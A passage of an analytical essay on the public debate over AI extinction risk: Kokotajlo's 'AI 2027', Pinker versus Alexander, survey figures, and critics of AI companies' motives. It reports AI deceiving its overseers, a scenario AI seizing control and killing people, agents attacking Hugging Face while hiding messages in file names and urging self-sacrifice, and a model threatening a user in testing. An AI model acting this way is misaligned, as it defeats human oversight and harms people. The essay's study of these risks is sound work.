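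1. In early 2027, AI agents become good enough to replace software engineers.
2. Cheap programming speeds up AI research. AI then takes over the research itself, which speeds it up further.
3. Within about a year, the leading company has AI that outperforms the best people at everything.
4. The company's researchers find signs that the AI is deceiving them. They choose a quick fix, which hides the problem.
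5. Fear of China persuades the American government to put the AI in charge of more and more of the economy and the armed forces.
6. Once the AI controls enough robots and weapons to manage without people, it kills them.

In the other ending, the company slows down and keeps control of the AI. Kokotajlo still finds that ending worrying, because even when the AI obeys, rulers whose wealth and armies come from machines no longer need the public's cooperation. Douthat thought such a world was hardly compatible with representative democracy.

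Douthat found the logic of the arms race reasonable but was most sceptical about the speed. He writes about American politics, including zoning, and argued that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot plumber would still need land, permits and suppliers. He guessed that mass production would take another five to ten years. Kokotajlo answered that a president who feared China would cut the red tape. He added that America converted car factories to make bombers within a couple of years during the Second World War, and thought a superintelligence might convert car factories to make robots in six months.

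Kokotajlo's better answer was that the delay might not matter. If the AI deceives the government for five years instead of one, people have more time to notice, but they could still miss it. Douthat's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the timetable, but it does little to show that AI is less dangerous.

Douthat also asked what intelligence can achieve. He said an AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola would be impressive, but that skill wouldn't give it control of a democracy. Hanania had similarly argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. Kokotajlo agreed that one has to ask how much power superhuman ability would bring in each skill. He had done this for factories, where there are historical comparisons. This is harder for persuasion and military strategy, which AI must also be good at for the scenario to happen.

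Douthat's best prediction was that an accident might do more for AI safety than any number of papers, because governments rarely regulate against a problem until people have experienced it. The wave of concern in September 2026 did follow a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody died. Vice-President JD Vance had already told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

### Pinker's four arguments and Alexander's answers

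Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has long called such scenarios far-fetched. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander replied at length, and Pinker answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) observes in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. According to IT Home, a Chinese site that summarised The Decoder's report on the open letter, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and badly constrained AI agents seriously. He rejects warnings of extinction. His case has four main parts, most of which appeared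 in some form in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

#### Intelligence is not a single quantity

Pinker objects to the idea of a scale of intelligence that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the same process keeps producing better models, one will eventually surpass people. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. Psychologists have found something similar in people and rats. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper which "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human because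 size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), although a cruise ship is larger than a person.

Alexander also attacks Pinker's record. In 2022 the two took part in an email discussion about GPT-3. Scott Aaronson recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. One blunder was failing to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do easily. In September 2026 a model slightly beyond GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models.

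Alexander has the stronger argument that AI's abilities tend to rise together. But the 80 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because models differ greatly in size and training, and a bigger model trained on more data will do better at almost everything. The figure is also weak evidence about abilities that nobody has tested.

Pinker's point that AI would still need experiments is harder to dismiss. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so even a famous proof by an AI doesn't show that it can do without experiments in other fields. However well an AI understands biology, it still has to wait for a drug trial to finish. Kokotajlo told Douthat that a superintelligence might learn more from each experiment than people do. It would then need fewer experiments, but it would still need some.

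#### Intelligence is not a wish to dominate

Pinker argues that people often want power because they evolved to, not because they can solve problems, and that a machine could therefore be brilliant without having any ambitions.

This is true, and it would be a good reply to anyone who expects AI to hate us, but most people who fear extinction have a different worry. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may seek both without caring about power for its own sake. Kokotajlo gave Douthat an example of how the wrong goal could arise. A call centre worker seems to want to solve your problem, but if their pay depends on something else, they will care about that too. Similarly, a company that rewards an AI for impressive research, and can punish only the lies it catches, may end up with an AI whose goal is to look honest rather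 than to be honest.

The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this account, because chasing a good test result too hard is very different from secretly pursuing one goal for years, as the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario does.

#### A clever machine would not misunderstand us so badly

In the best-known extinction story, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker considers the story absurd. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that a machine clever enough to do this would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it to.

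He has turned out to be largely right about understanding. Language models usually interpret vague requests correctly, which many people who worried about literal-minded machines did not expect. But an AI could understand what someone wants without wanting it too, as a swindler does with a customer. In "AI 2027" the AI knows exactly what its makers intended and pretends to go along, so the story doesn't depend on a misunderstanding.

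#### Engineers build safeguards, and AI depends on people

Pinker compares AI to other technologies, which engineers test and improve as they go. According to Robbins, Pinker adds in his November reply that AI relies on chips and electricity that people provide.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the first half of this argument. Jesse Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, a guide for general readers, notes that OpenAI didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Pinker concedes that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He responds by calling for independent oversight, accountability and human control. That is sensible, but it replaces a prediction that engineers will make AI safe with a recommendation that they should, which Alexander doesn't dispute.

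AI's dependence on people protects them for now, because an AI that killed everyone today would soon have no electricity. But the protection lasts only as long as people control the factories and power stations, and Alexander expects them to hand over control because AI will run them more cheaply. This dependence also would not prevent lesser disasters such as Amodei's botnet, which would run on computers that people were already keeping switched on.

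#### Where the exchange ended

Pinker begins his reply by noting that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year Kokotajlo and his co-authors had thought most likely for their scenario. This is a fair complaint about a memorable title, but the most likely year can still be unlikely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo told Douthat a month after publication that he already leaned towards 2028. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against the scenario.

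Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he didn't feel the two had made progress, though he said this might be bias. They disagree less about practice than about philosophy. Someone who fears only cyberattacks and someone who fears extinction would both restrict what AI agents can reach and monitor what they do. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, thinks the fear of extinction gets in the way of this work. He cites an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal as an ordinary security failure, and says the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes such dangers worse.

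Korman may be right about how the laboratories spend their attention. Better ordinary security and monitoring can deal with most of the problem if people are still able to supervise the models of a few years from now. Otherwise, there is a case for slowing down until they can. Alexander wants this, but Pinker's arguments give no reason for it.

### What the extinction percentages mean

Many columns about AI risk cite a percentage. Noah Smith used the best-known survey to show that fear of extinction was common among AI researchers long before Coxon resigned. He reports a median risk estimate of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording, and a mean between 15 and 20 percent.

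The survey was by Katja Grace and colleagues, who put their questions to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They collected the answers in late 2023, and 2,778 people responded, roughly 15 percent of those they contacted. Different respondents got different versions of the question about catastrophe:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
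| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% | 19% |
| The same outcome as in the first version, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 62 percent. The median is 5 and the mean is 16, much as in the survey. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to 6. A columnist who writes that researchers see a 16 percent chance of catastrophe is therefore citing an average that matches few researchers' own estimates.

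Each of these questions groups extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Smith writes that more than half of the researchers saw a "significant chance" of extinction or something similarly bad, which is true only if 5 percent counts as significant. Researchers who worry about the subject may also have been more willing to answer.

These points make the usual headline too alarming, but "only 5 percent" can sound too reassuring, because the outcome in question is severe and half the respondents gave it at least that probability. They answered before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems, so their views may have changed.

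The answers are inconsistent with one another. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave a median twice as high as those who got the broader one, probably because the narrower question suggested a vivid story. A similar inconsistency appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about timing. Machines outperforming people at every task is nearly the same event as machines being able to fully automate every occupation, but the combined forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.

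Individual estimates are also hard to compare. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers a decade, while Hinton's of 10 to 20 percent covers thirty years. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Pinker puts Alexander's estimate at between one in five and one in three, but the two figures come from different posts. Alexander gave the higher one in 2023 and had lowered it to 20 percent by June 2026, although AI had become far more capable in the meantime.

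Prospect complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best about its dangers. Building a model does teach people how poorly its makers understand it, but not how to forecast an event that has never happened. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, dismisses numerical estimates of the risk as "moods with decimal points". He is largely right that their precision is unwarranted, but anyone who calls extinction preposterous is also giving a very low probability, on no firmer statistical basis. The estimates are useful for very little beyond showing that many well-informed people don't consider the risk negligible.

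### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's middle position

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and wanting to leave things as they are. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive much more slowly, at the pace people and organisations can change.

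Kapoor and Narayanan had set out the basic argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that appeared in the same month as "AI 2027". One of their examples was the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers. A hospital or a court that buys an AI system may have to reorganise itself in the same way.

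The November essay treats the automation of AI research as a serious possibility but does not assume that it would lead to superintelligence. One reason it gives is a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and open-ended ones. An AI can practise the first kind millions of times and learn from every result, but nobody can judge a foreign policy or a theory of depression that quickly.

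This is the most convincing account of why AI may change the economy more slowly than its abilities suggest, and it gives Douthat's remark about zoning a proper foundation. But slow adoption by institutions is weaker protection against harm, because a criminal can use an AI system without a committee's approval, even if a hospital takes ten years to adopt one safely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any institution adopting them first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan partly answer this objection by calling for institutional reform and for more work on resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them. Their argument also assumes that institutions will keep the constraints that slow adoption. In Kokotajlo's scenario, governments remove those constraints out of fear of China, and the race argument gives them a reason to do so.

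### Singal's guide for readers

Most people who write about AI in newspapers can't judge the technical evidence themselves. Singal, a journalist who usually covers social science, is frank about this in his September 2026 guide. He describes himself as "pretty worried" but can't quantify that worry and doesn't know which policies are right. He tries to rule out bad arguments rather than decide which experts are right.

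One of these is that the people who worry about AI are odd. Many belong to the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason more carefully and overcome bias, or to effective altruism, which applies similar methods to charity. Both are heavily male, and some members have unusual private lives. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows people in these circles, thinks none of this bears on whether the worriers are right about AI.

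Singal's example is a New York Times column by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport argued that when leading AI figures sound apocalyptic, it doesn't mean they have seen secret evidence, because rationalists have always talked about AI that way. He contrasted these figures with calmer voices, including the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Singal replies that the Chinese Communist Party is a strange authority to defer to, and that Huang has more to lose from public alarm than almost anyone.

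Singal is right about the calmer voices, but he gives too little attention to the better half of Newport's argument. If a group already believed that AI would transform the world before any of its members had worked on a modern model, a reader can learn little from their still believing it. The same applies to Pinker, who was sceptical before those models existed. Newport's point doesn't apply to Hinton, who became afraid late and from outside the movement, and it doesn't explain the answers of the many ordinary researchers in Grace's survey.

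Singal also reports facts that don't depend on anyone's reputation. METR, an organisation that investigates AI incidents, found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had used file names to pass messages to one another, and that one had asked another to sacrifice itself for the task. OpenAI had restricted what METR could examine. Readers can learn more from these details than from the private lives of the people discussing them. Singal's method is limited because he tells readers which arguments to ignore but leaves them to decide how worried to be.

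### How the sceptical forecasts of 2025 have held up

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better. In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in The New York Times that the dream of imminent superintelligence was fading. He thought that making models bigger no longer produced worthwhile gains and that AGI by 2027 was unlikely. Between those two articles, Schmidt and Xu used a survey of researchers to make a similar point.

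A year later the claim that progress had stalled looks plainly wrong. Besides Navier–Stokes, OpenAI published solutions in October 2026 to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that each problem was allotted an average of three hours of heavy computing. The system that produced the proofs did more than repeat its training data, because nobody had written them before. The results also weaken Douthat's hopeful suggestion that hallucination, the tendency to make things up, would limit how far AI could go. It hasn't done so in mathematics, at least, because someone can check the proofs and discard the bad ones.

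Marcus has a partial defence. He objected mainly to the idea that bigger models trained on more text would be enough, and companies have since relied heavily on other methods, such as training models by trial and error and letting them use tools. Sceptics who predicted that one method would stop producing gains may have been right about that but underestimated the industry's ability to find others.

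The mathematical results don't show that AI can do without experiments, that a superhuman mathematician could take over a country, or that hospitals will change faster than factories once did. They also aren't evidence that AI wants to harm anyone. The break-ins of July 2026 are more relevant to that question, but they mainly undermine the assumption that companies would keep their own agents under control.

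Douthat's forecast about robot plumbers remains open. His five to ten years start only when a superintelligence has worked out how to build one.

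## Accusations about who profits from the warnings and from the race

Few columnists can settle whether superintelligence is close or dangerous, and many ask instead who makes money if readers believe that it is. This argument has two versions. In the first, AI companies warn of catastrophe because alarmed governments will write rules that shut out competitors, and because investors will pay more for shares in something so powerful. In the second, the companies talk about China because an alarmed government will buy their products, help them build data centres and regulate them lightly. Columnists often go on to treat the companies' claims as false, but someone with these motives might make a claim whether or not it is true.

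### Who gains from the warnings

The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) makes the first accusation most rudely. It appeared two days after Amodei called for pacing. The editors imply that he is a phony and want him to "shut up and code". They take most of their argument from David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump. Sacks argues that Anthropic can stop on its own if it thinks progress is dangerous, so its wish for an exemption from competition law looks like an attempt to form a cartel. He also thinks companies have selfish reasons to be cautious, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

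By raising lawsuits over cyberattacks, the editors concede that Anthropic's models could help cause one, which is a good part of what Amodei was warning about. That makes the point odd support for the accusation. Jeremy Kahn had made a friendlier version of the point about customers in Fortune (2026), months before the pacing essay. He wrote that much of what Anthropic does to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable, so an earlier Amodei essay about the dangers also served as marketing. Kahn added that this didn't make Amodei insincere. A carmaker known for safety likewise profits when people talk about the real danger of crashes.

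Mint quotes analysts at PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investment, who call AI companies' safety appeals "tactical market strategies". The analysts argue that outside audits, slower development and complicated rules could keep out open-weight startups that can't afford to comply. Mint adds that dramatic hints of power help justify high valuations.

The argument about barriers is the better of the two, because complying with rules costs a small company proportionally more. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. A startup with $200 million in annual revenue would have to spend all of it to pay the same amount. Regulators could ask less of smaller companies, and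 Amodei's proposal covers only companies at the frontier, which most startups will never reach. The exception is a startup that gives away a model nearly as good as Anthropic's, which is the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing in July 2026 but did not support a blanket ban on open-weight models. Testing before release would still be harder on open-weight developers because nobody can recall their models, which is also the best reason to test the models first.

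The American Conservative article also questions the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei's essay names as an example. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Readers should still know about the family tie, especially since METR's best-known investigation, of the Hugging Face attack, concerned Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and so doesn't show that METR would be equally hard on Anthropic.

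### What pacing would cost Anthropic

The timing seems to make the claim about valuations easy to believe. Anthropic filed confidential papers for a share sale on 1 June 2026, about a week after investors had reportedly valued it at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Ten days later, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, mentioned critics who saw the warnings as a calculated move to win over investors.

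If the warnings are meant to make money, the September essay may have worked against that aim. *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, an Economist article that ran in the Hindustan Times, reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might lower the price or postpone it. Altman said that this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the slowdown pledges also unsettled some startups that buy from the two companies. By mid-October some investors were talking about a value of $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, but The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown* attributes that to slower revenue growth, so the essay's effect is unclear.

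That month Amodei spoke to prospective shareholders in San Francisco. Globes' *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר?* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he repeated the company's commitment to safety but, according to someone in the room, avoided any warning about extinction. An executive who thought such warnings raised the share price would surely have used them there. The omission therefore counts against the valuation theory, though it also suggests that Amodei adjusts his message to his audience.

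Fear of cyberattacks fits the accusation better. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* describes cyber-defence as a major future business for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both need new sources of growth. Companies whose models make hacking easier can also sell protection against it. But the founders interviewed say the models are very good at finding security flaws, so in this case the companies profit from a real danger.

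A slowdown would cost Anthropic far more if its competitors did not join it. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) cites figures from the company's share prospectus showing that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter. Many customers have no long-term contract. They could switch to a competitor's newer model if Anthropic alone held one back, but if every leading company held back, they would have nothing newer to switch to and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models.

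The cartel charge deserves more attention than the Free Beacon's tone suggests. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, only $2.4 billion of it to serve paying customers. The remaining $6.5 billion, presumably spent mostly on research and training, equaled about 40 cents for every dollar of revenue, while the company's overall loss was about four cents per dollar. If all the leading companies had agreed to spend somewhat less on improving their models, Anthropic might have made a profit, and competitors form cartels to make this kind of saving.

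A joint slowdown would also cost Anthropic a great deal. The company has promised nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum payments for computing and signed leases worth about $321 billion more. It owes this money even if its models improve slowly, and it needs rapid growth to pay it. A slowdown would also give the makers of cheap open-weight models time to catch up, unless rules or chip controls held them back too.

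Amodei was fairly open about the commercial side. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the one step Anthropic took alone, admitting evaluators, doesn't slow anything down. Ten days before the essay, Anthropic had also promised customers that its new models' safeguards would interrupt them less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) puts the promised reduction at 85 percent for medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60 percent for cybersecurity. Filters that raise fewer false alarms could explain those figures, but the promise was plainly meant to attract business.

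In November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is short, but Anthropic made it without waiting for its competitors, which the Free Beacon had said a sincere company would do.

### Who gains from the race

Transformer made the fullest case for the second accusation in an investigation published in May 2026. Its account of the companies' lobbying begins in 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned them that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", though China had nothing to do with the scandal. Two years earlier, while courting the Chinese government, he had gone for a publicised jog around Tiananmen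 Square. His change of tone is better evidence of strategy than the warning itself, because it came when his interests changed.

In 2021 a national security commission led by Eric Schmidt, with many members from the industry, warned that America was unprepared for China's progress in AI. It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial AI companies. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armies, said America must "dominate". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

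These figures show who benefited, but not that the warnings led to the contracts. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved, and its AI budget grew by much less than the commission wanted. The $10 billion is also only the most the Army can spend under a 2025 agreement that runs for up to ten years and combined dozens of existing contracts. Transformer's better evidence that the warnings mattered is a remark by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

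Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's writer is a resident journalist. The foundation wants to reduce catastrophic risks, and people who use the race story often oppose the rules it would favour. But it also gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two research centres, CSET and RAND, that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy of slowing China down. The article's conclusion therefore suits the funder in one way and embarrasses it in another, which is slight evidence of the writer's independence.

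Other critics make the same accusation more broadly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, says that industry and national security figures use the race with China as an argument against competition law and privacy rules and for state support. The Financial Times' *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025) calls the idea of a final battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool".

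Companies use the race story to argue for different policies, though. Zuckerberg used it in 2018 to resist rules, while Anthropic uses it to ask for tighter export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales in China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an essay calling for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Transformer, the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who sincerely believed the essay would make the same investments, so we can't tell from them whether the belief or the wish to profit came first.

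Amodei faces both accusations, since Transformer also names him as an important promoter of the race story. The two accusations are consistent with each other, because the combination he recommends, in which American competitors slow down together and Chinese competitors get fewer chips, suits Anthropic better than either half would alone. But someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and the Chinese government would recommend the same combination.

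### Wang's advertisement and Wang's warning

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code that readers could scan to find a letter.

In the letter, which Scale AI published, Wang made five requests: more government spending on AI, divided differently; a review of regulations that affect AI workers; federal data made ready for AI; cheap energy; and safety standards that would not stifle innovation. The first mattered most to Scale, which employs large numbers of contractors to label data for training AI. Wang wrote that the government put about 90 percent of its AI investment into algorithms, while the leading companies put 30 percent into data. If the government copied the companies, the share it spends on data would at least triple. Wang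 also wanted total spending to exceed China's, and offered Scale as "a partner".

So the link between the argument and the writer's business is unusually direct. Reed Albergotti, who interviewed Wang for *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025), still called it a "huge mistake" to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the nuclear weapons laboratory, and had warned about China for years. In the same interview he said, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

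Twenty-two months later, on 22 November 2026, Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He now called safety work "extremely urgent" and, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, found it hard to imagine anyone keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint.

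Wang had changed jobs in the meantime. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025 and made him its chief AI officer, as Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* reports. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A company in Meta's position gains if the leaders stop using AI to improve AI. Wang also praised Zuckerberg for urging every laboratory, including Meta's, to spend most of its computing power on serving customers, of whom Meta already has more than a billion.

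Profit can therefore explain both the advertisement and the warning. It could also have explained silence, since Meta has little to gain from frightening its users. Because this explanation fits anything Wang might have done, readers can learn very little from it about his actual reasons. It is at least as plausible that he learned something from nearly two years of rapid progress in AI.

What Meta does next will be more informative. Wang says Meta delayed its Muse agent for months for safety reasons. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, agreed with most of the warning but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

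### Executives as guest essayists

Everyone can see that an advertisement is an advertisement. Executives can ask the government for much the same things in a guest essay, where their interest is less obvious. Three essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic show how closely the requests matched the companies' interests:

| Essay | What the writer asked for | What the company stood to gain | What the paper told readers |
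|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, The Washington Post, July 2024 | Better security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on AI exports and foreign investment, bodies to set global norms | Political support for its most expensive needs | Altman's job |
| Amodei and Matt Pottinger, The Wall Street Journal, January 2025 | Strong export controls and government action to keep the American lead | Chinese competitors with fewer chips | Both men's jobs, and Pottinger's time in the first Trump administration |
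| Amodei, The New York Times, June 2025 | No ten-year freeze on state AI laws; a federal rule that companies disclose how they test their models | Competitors forced to do what Anthropic already did | Amodei's job |

Altman asked for the most and offered the least in return. Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024) reports that he wrote that the world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI and that "There is no third option". GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detects an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The same day, the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for safety laws, objected that better security and export controls weren't enough. It complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that the agenda had turned out to contain no concrete safety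 proposals. The group had its own cause to promote, but none of the four requests Ma describes would have restricted OpenAI.

Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, chaired the China programme at a Washington think tank. He and Amodei warned in The Wall Street Journal that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. The newspaper's note gave both men's positions but did not mention that Anthropic had agreed two months earlier, with Palantir and Amazon, to supply its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Readers might have wanted to know about that agreement, because the two men wrote that AI could extend America's military lead.

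Amodei's New York Times essay is harder to explain by profit. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened a user, and asked Congress for transparency rules instead of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Readers quickly suspected a trick. On the technology forum Slashdot, a commenter on *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) wrote that a big company wants "a ton of regulation because that blocks competitors". That motive fits the disclosure rule, which would mostly have turned the voluntary practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into law. But it doesn't explain why Amodei opposed the freeze, which a company that wanted only to avoid trouble would have welcomed.

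In all three cases the paper disclosed the writer's job title but left readers to work out what the proposal would do for the writer's company. An editor could easily add a sentence explaining this, which would help readers more than the title does.

### What a motive can and cannot show

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the person giving it stands to profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a danger is 50 percent likely to be real, and that an executive would warn about it nine times in ten if it were. If the executive has nothing to gain, and so would warn only one time in ten if the danger weren't real, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 90 percent. If the warning is profitable and the executive would give it six times in ten even when the danger isn't real, the estimate should rise only to 60 percent. If the executive would warn just as often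 either way, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

A profit motive can thus be a reason to disregard a warning entirely, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. The same applies to claims about the race. If a defence contractor says that China is racing to build superintelligence, a reader who gives the claim no weight should keep their earlier view rather than conclude that China isn't racing.

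A speaker's motive also matters more when readers have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders could investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the victim had good reason to describe it accurately, so Amodei's profits are almost irrelevant to whether it happened. They matter more to his claim that AI is speeding up its own development, because the companies hold much of the evidence. That is a good argument for letting in evaluators whom the company doesn't choose or pay.

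Columnists who want to judge sincerity as well should look for choices that left the speaker worse off and that a selfish company would not have made. These are rarer than they seem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed enormous computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop by itself if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei then listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and quarrelling with the US Department of War. He remarked that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these decisions.

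In August 2026 Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its rules. They had provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue that year, or roughly $2 billion. Globes reports that these customers were using Claude's answers to train their own models, so cutting them off also protected Anthropic from being copied.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War is harder to explain as advertising. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, although it had a $200 million defence contract. Trump later said he had fired the company "like dogs". The refusal may have pleased some employees and customers, but angering the government that regulates the company was risky. The Free Beacon's editors mention the quarrel, and even that the department was paying Anthropic at the time, without noticing that the quarrel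 weakens their case.

The weakened safety policy is the best evidence on the other side. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, complained that Anthropic had rewritten its rules "because the rules became inconvenient". A company gives up little by promising to slow down alone until it has to keep the promise, and Anthropic withdrew its promise while its competitors were close behind. Amodei says he prefers joint action because a company that stops alone changes little. He may be right, but a company that didn't want to stop would give the same reason.

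## What Chinese state media say

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei's essay appeared, Global Times reporters interviewed three Chinese experts for an article that attributed the essay to commercial motives. People's Daily Online reprinted it as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the reporters that when people think AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open models. The article also includes similar remarks by American sceptics. But Liu also urged people to take the long-term risks seriously. Many of the Chinese replies combine an attack on Amodei's motives with an admission that AI is dangerous.

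### Four publications and their readers

The main publications all answer to the Communist Party but carry different weight:

| Publication | Run by | Main readers | Weight as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi | The party's Central Committee | Party officials | High; Xi's speeches often appear in it |
| China Daily | The party's propaganda department | Foreigners | Moderate; its editorials usually put the official line politely |
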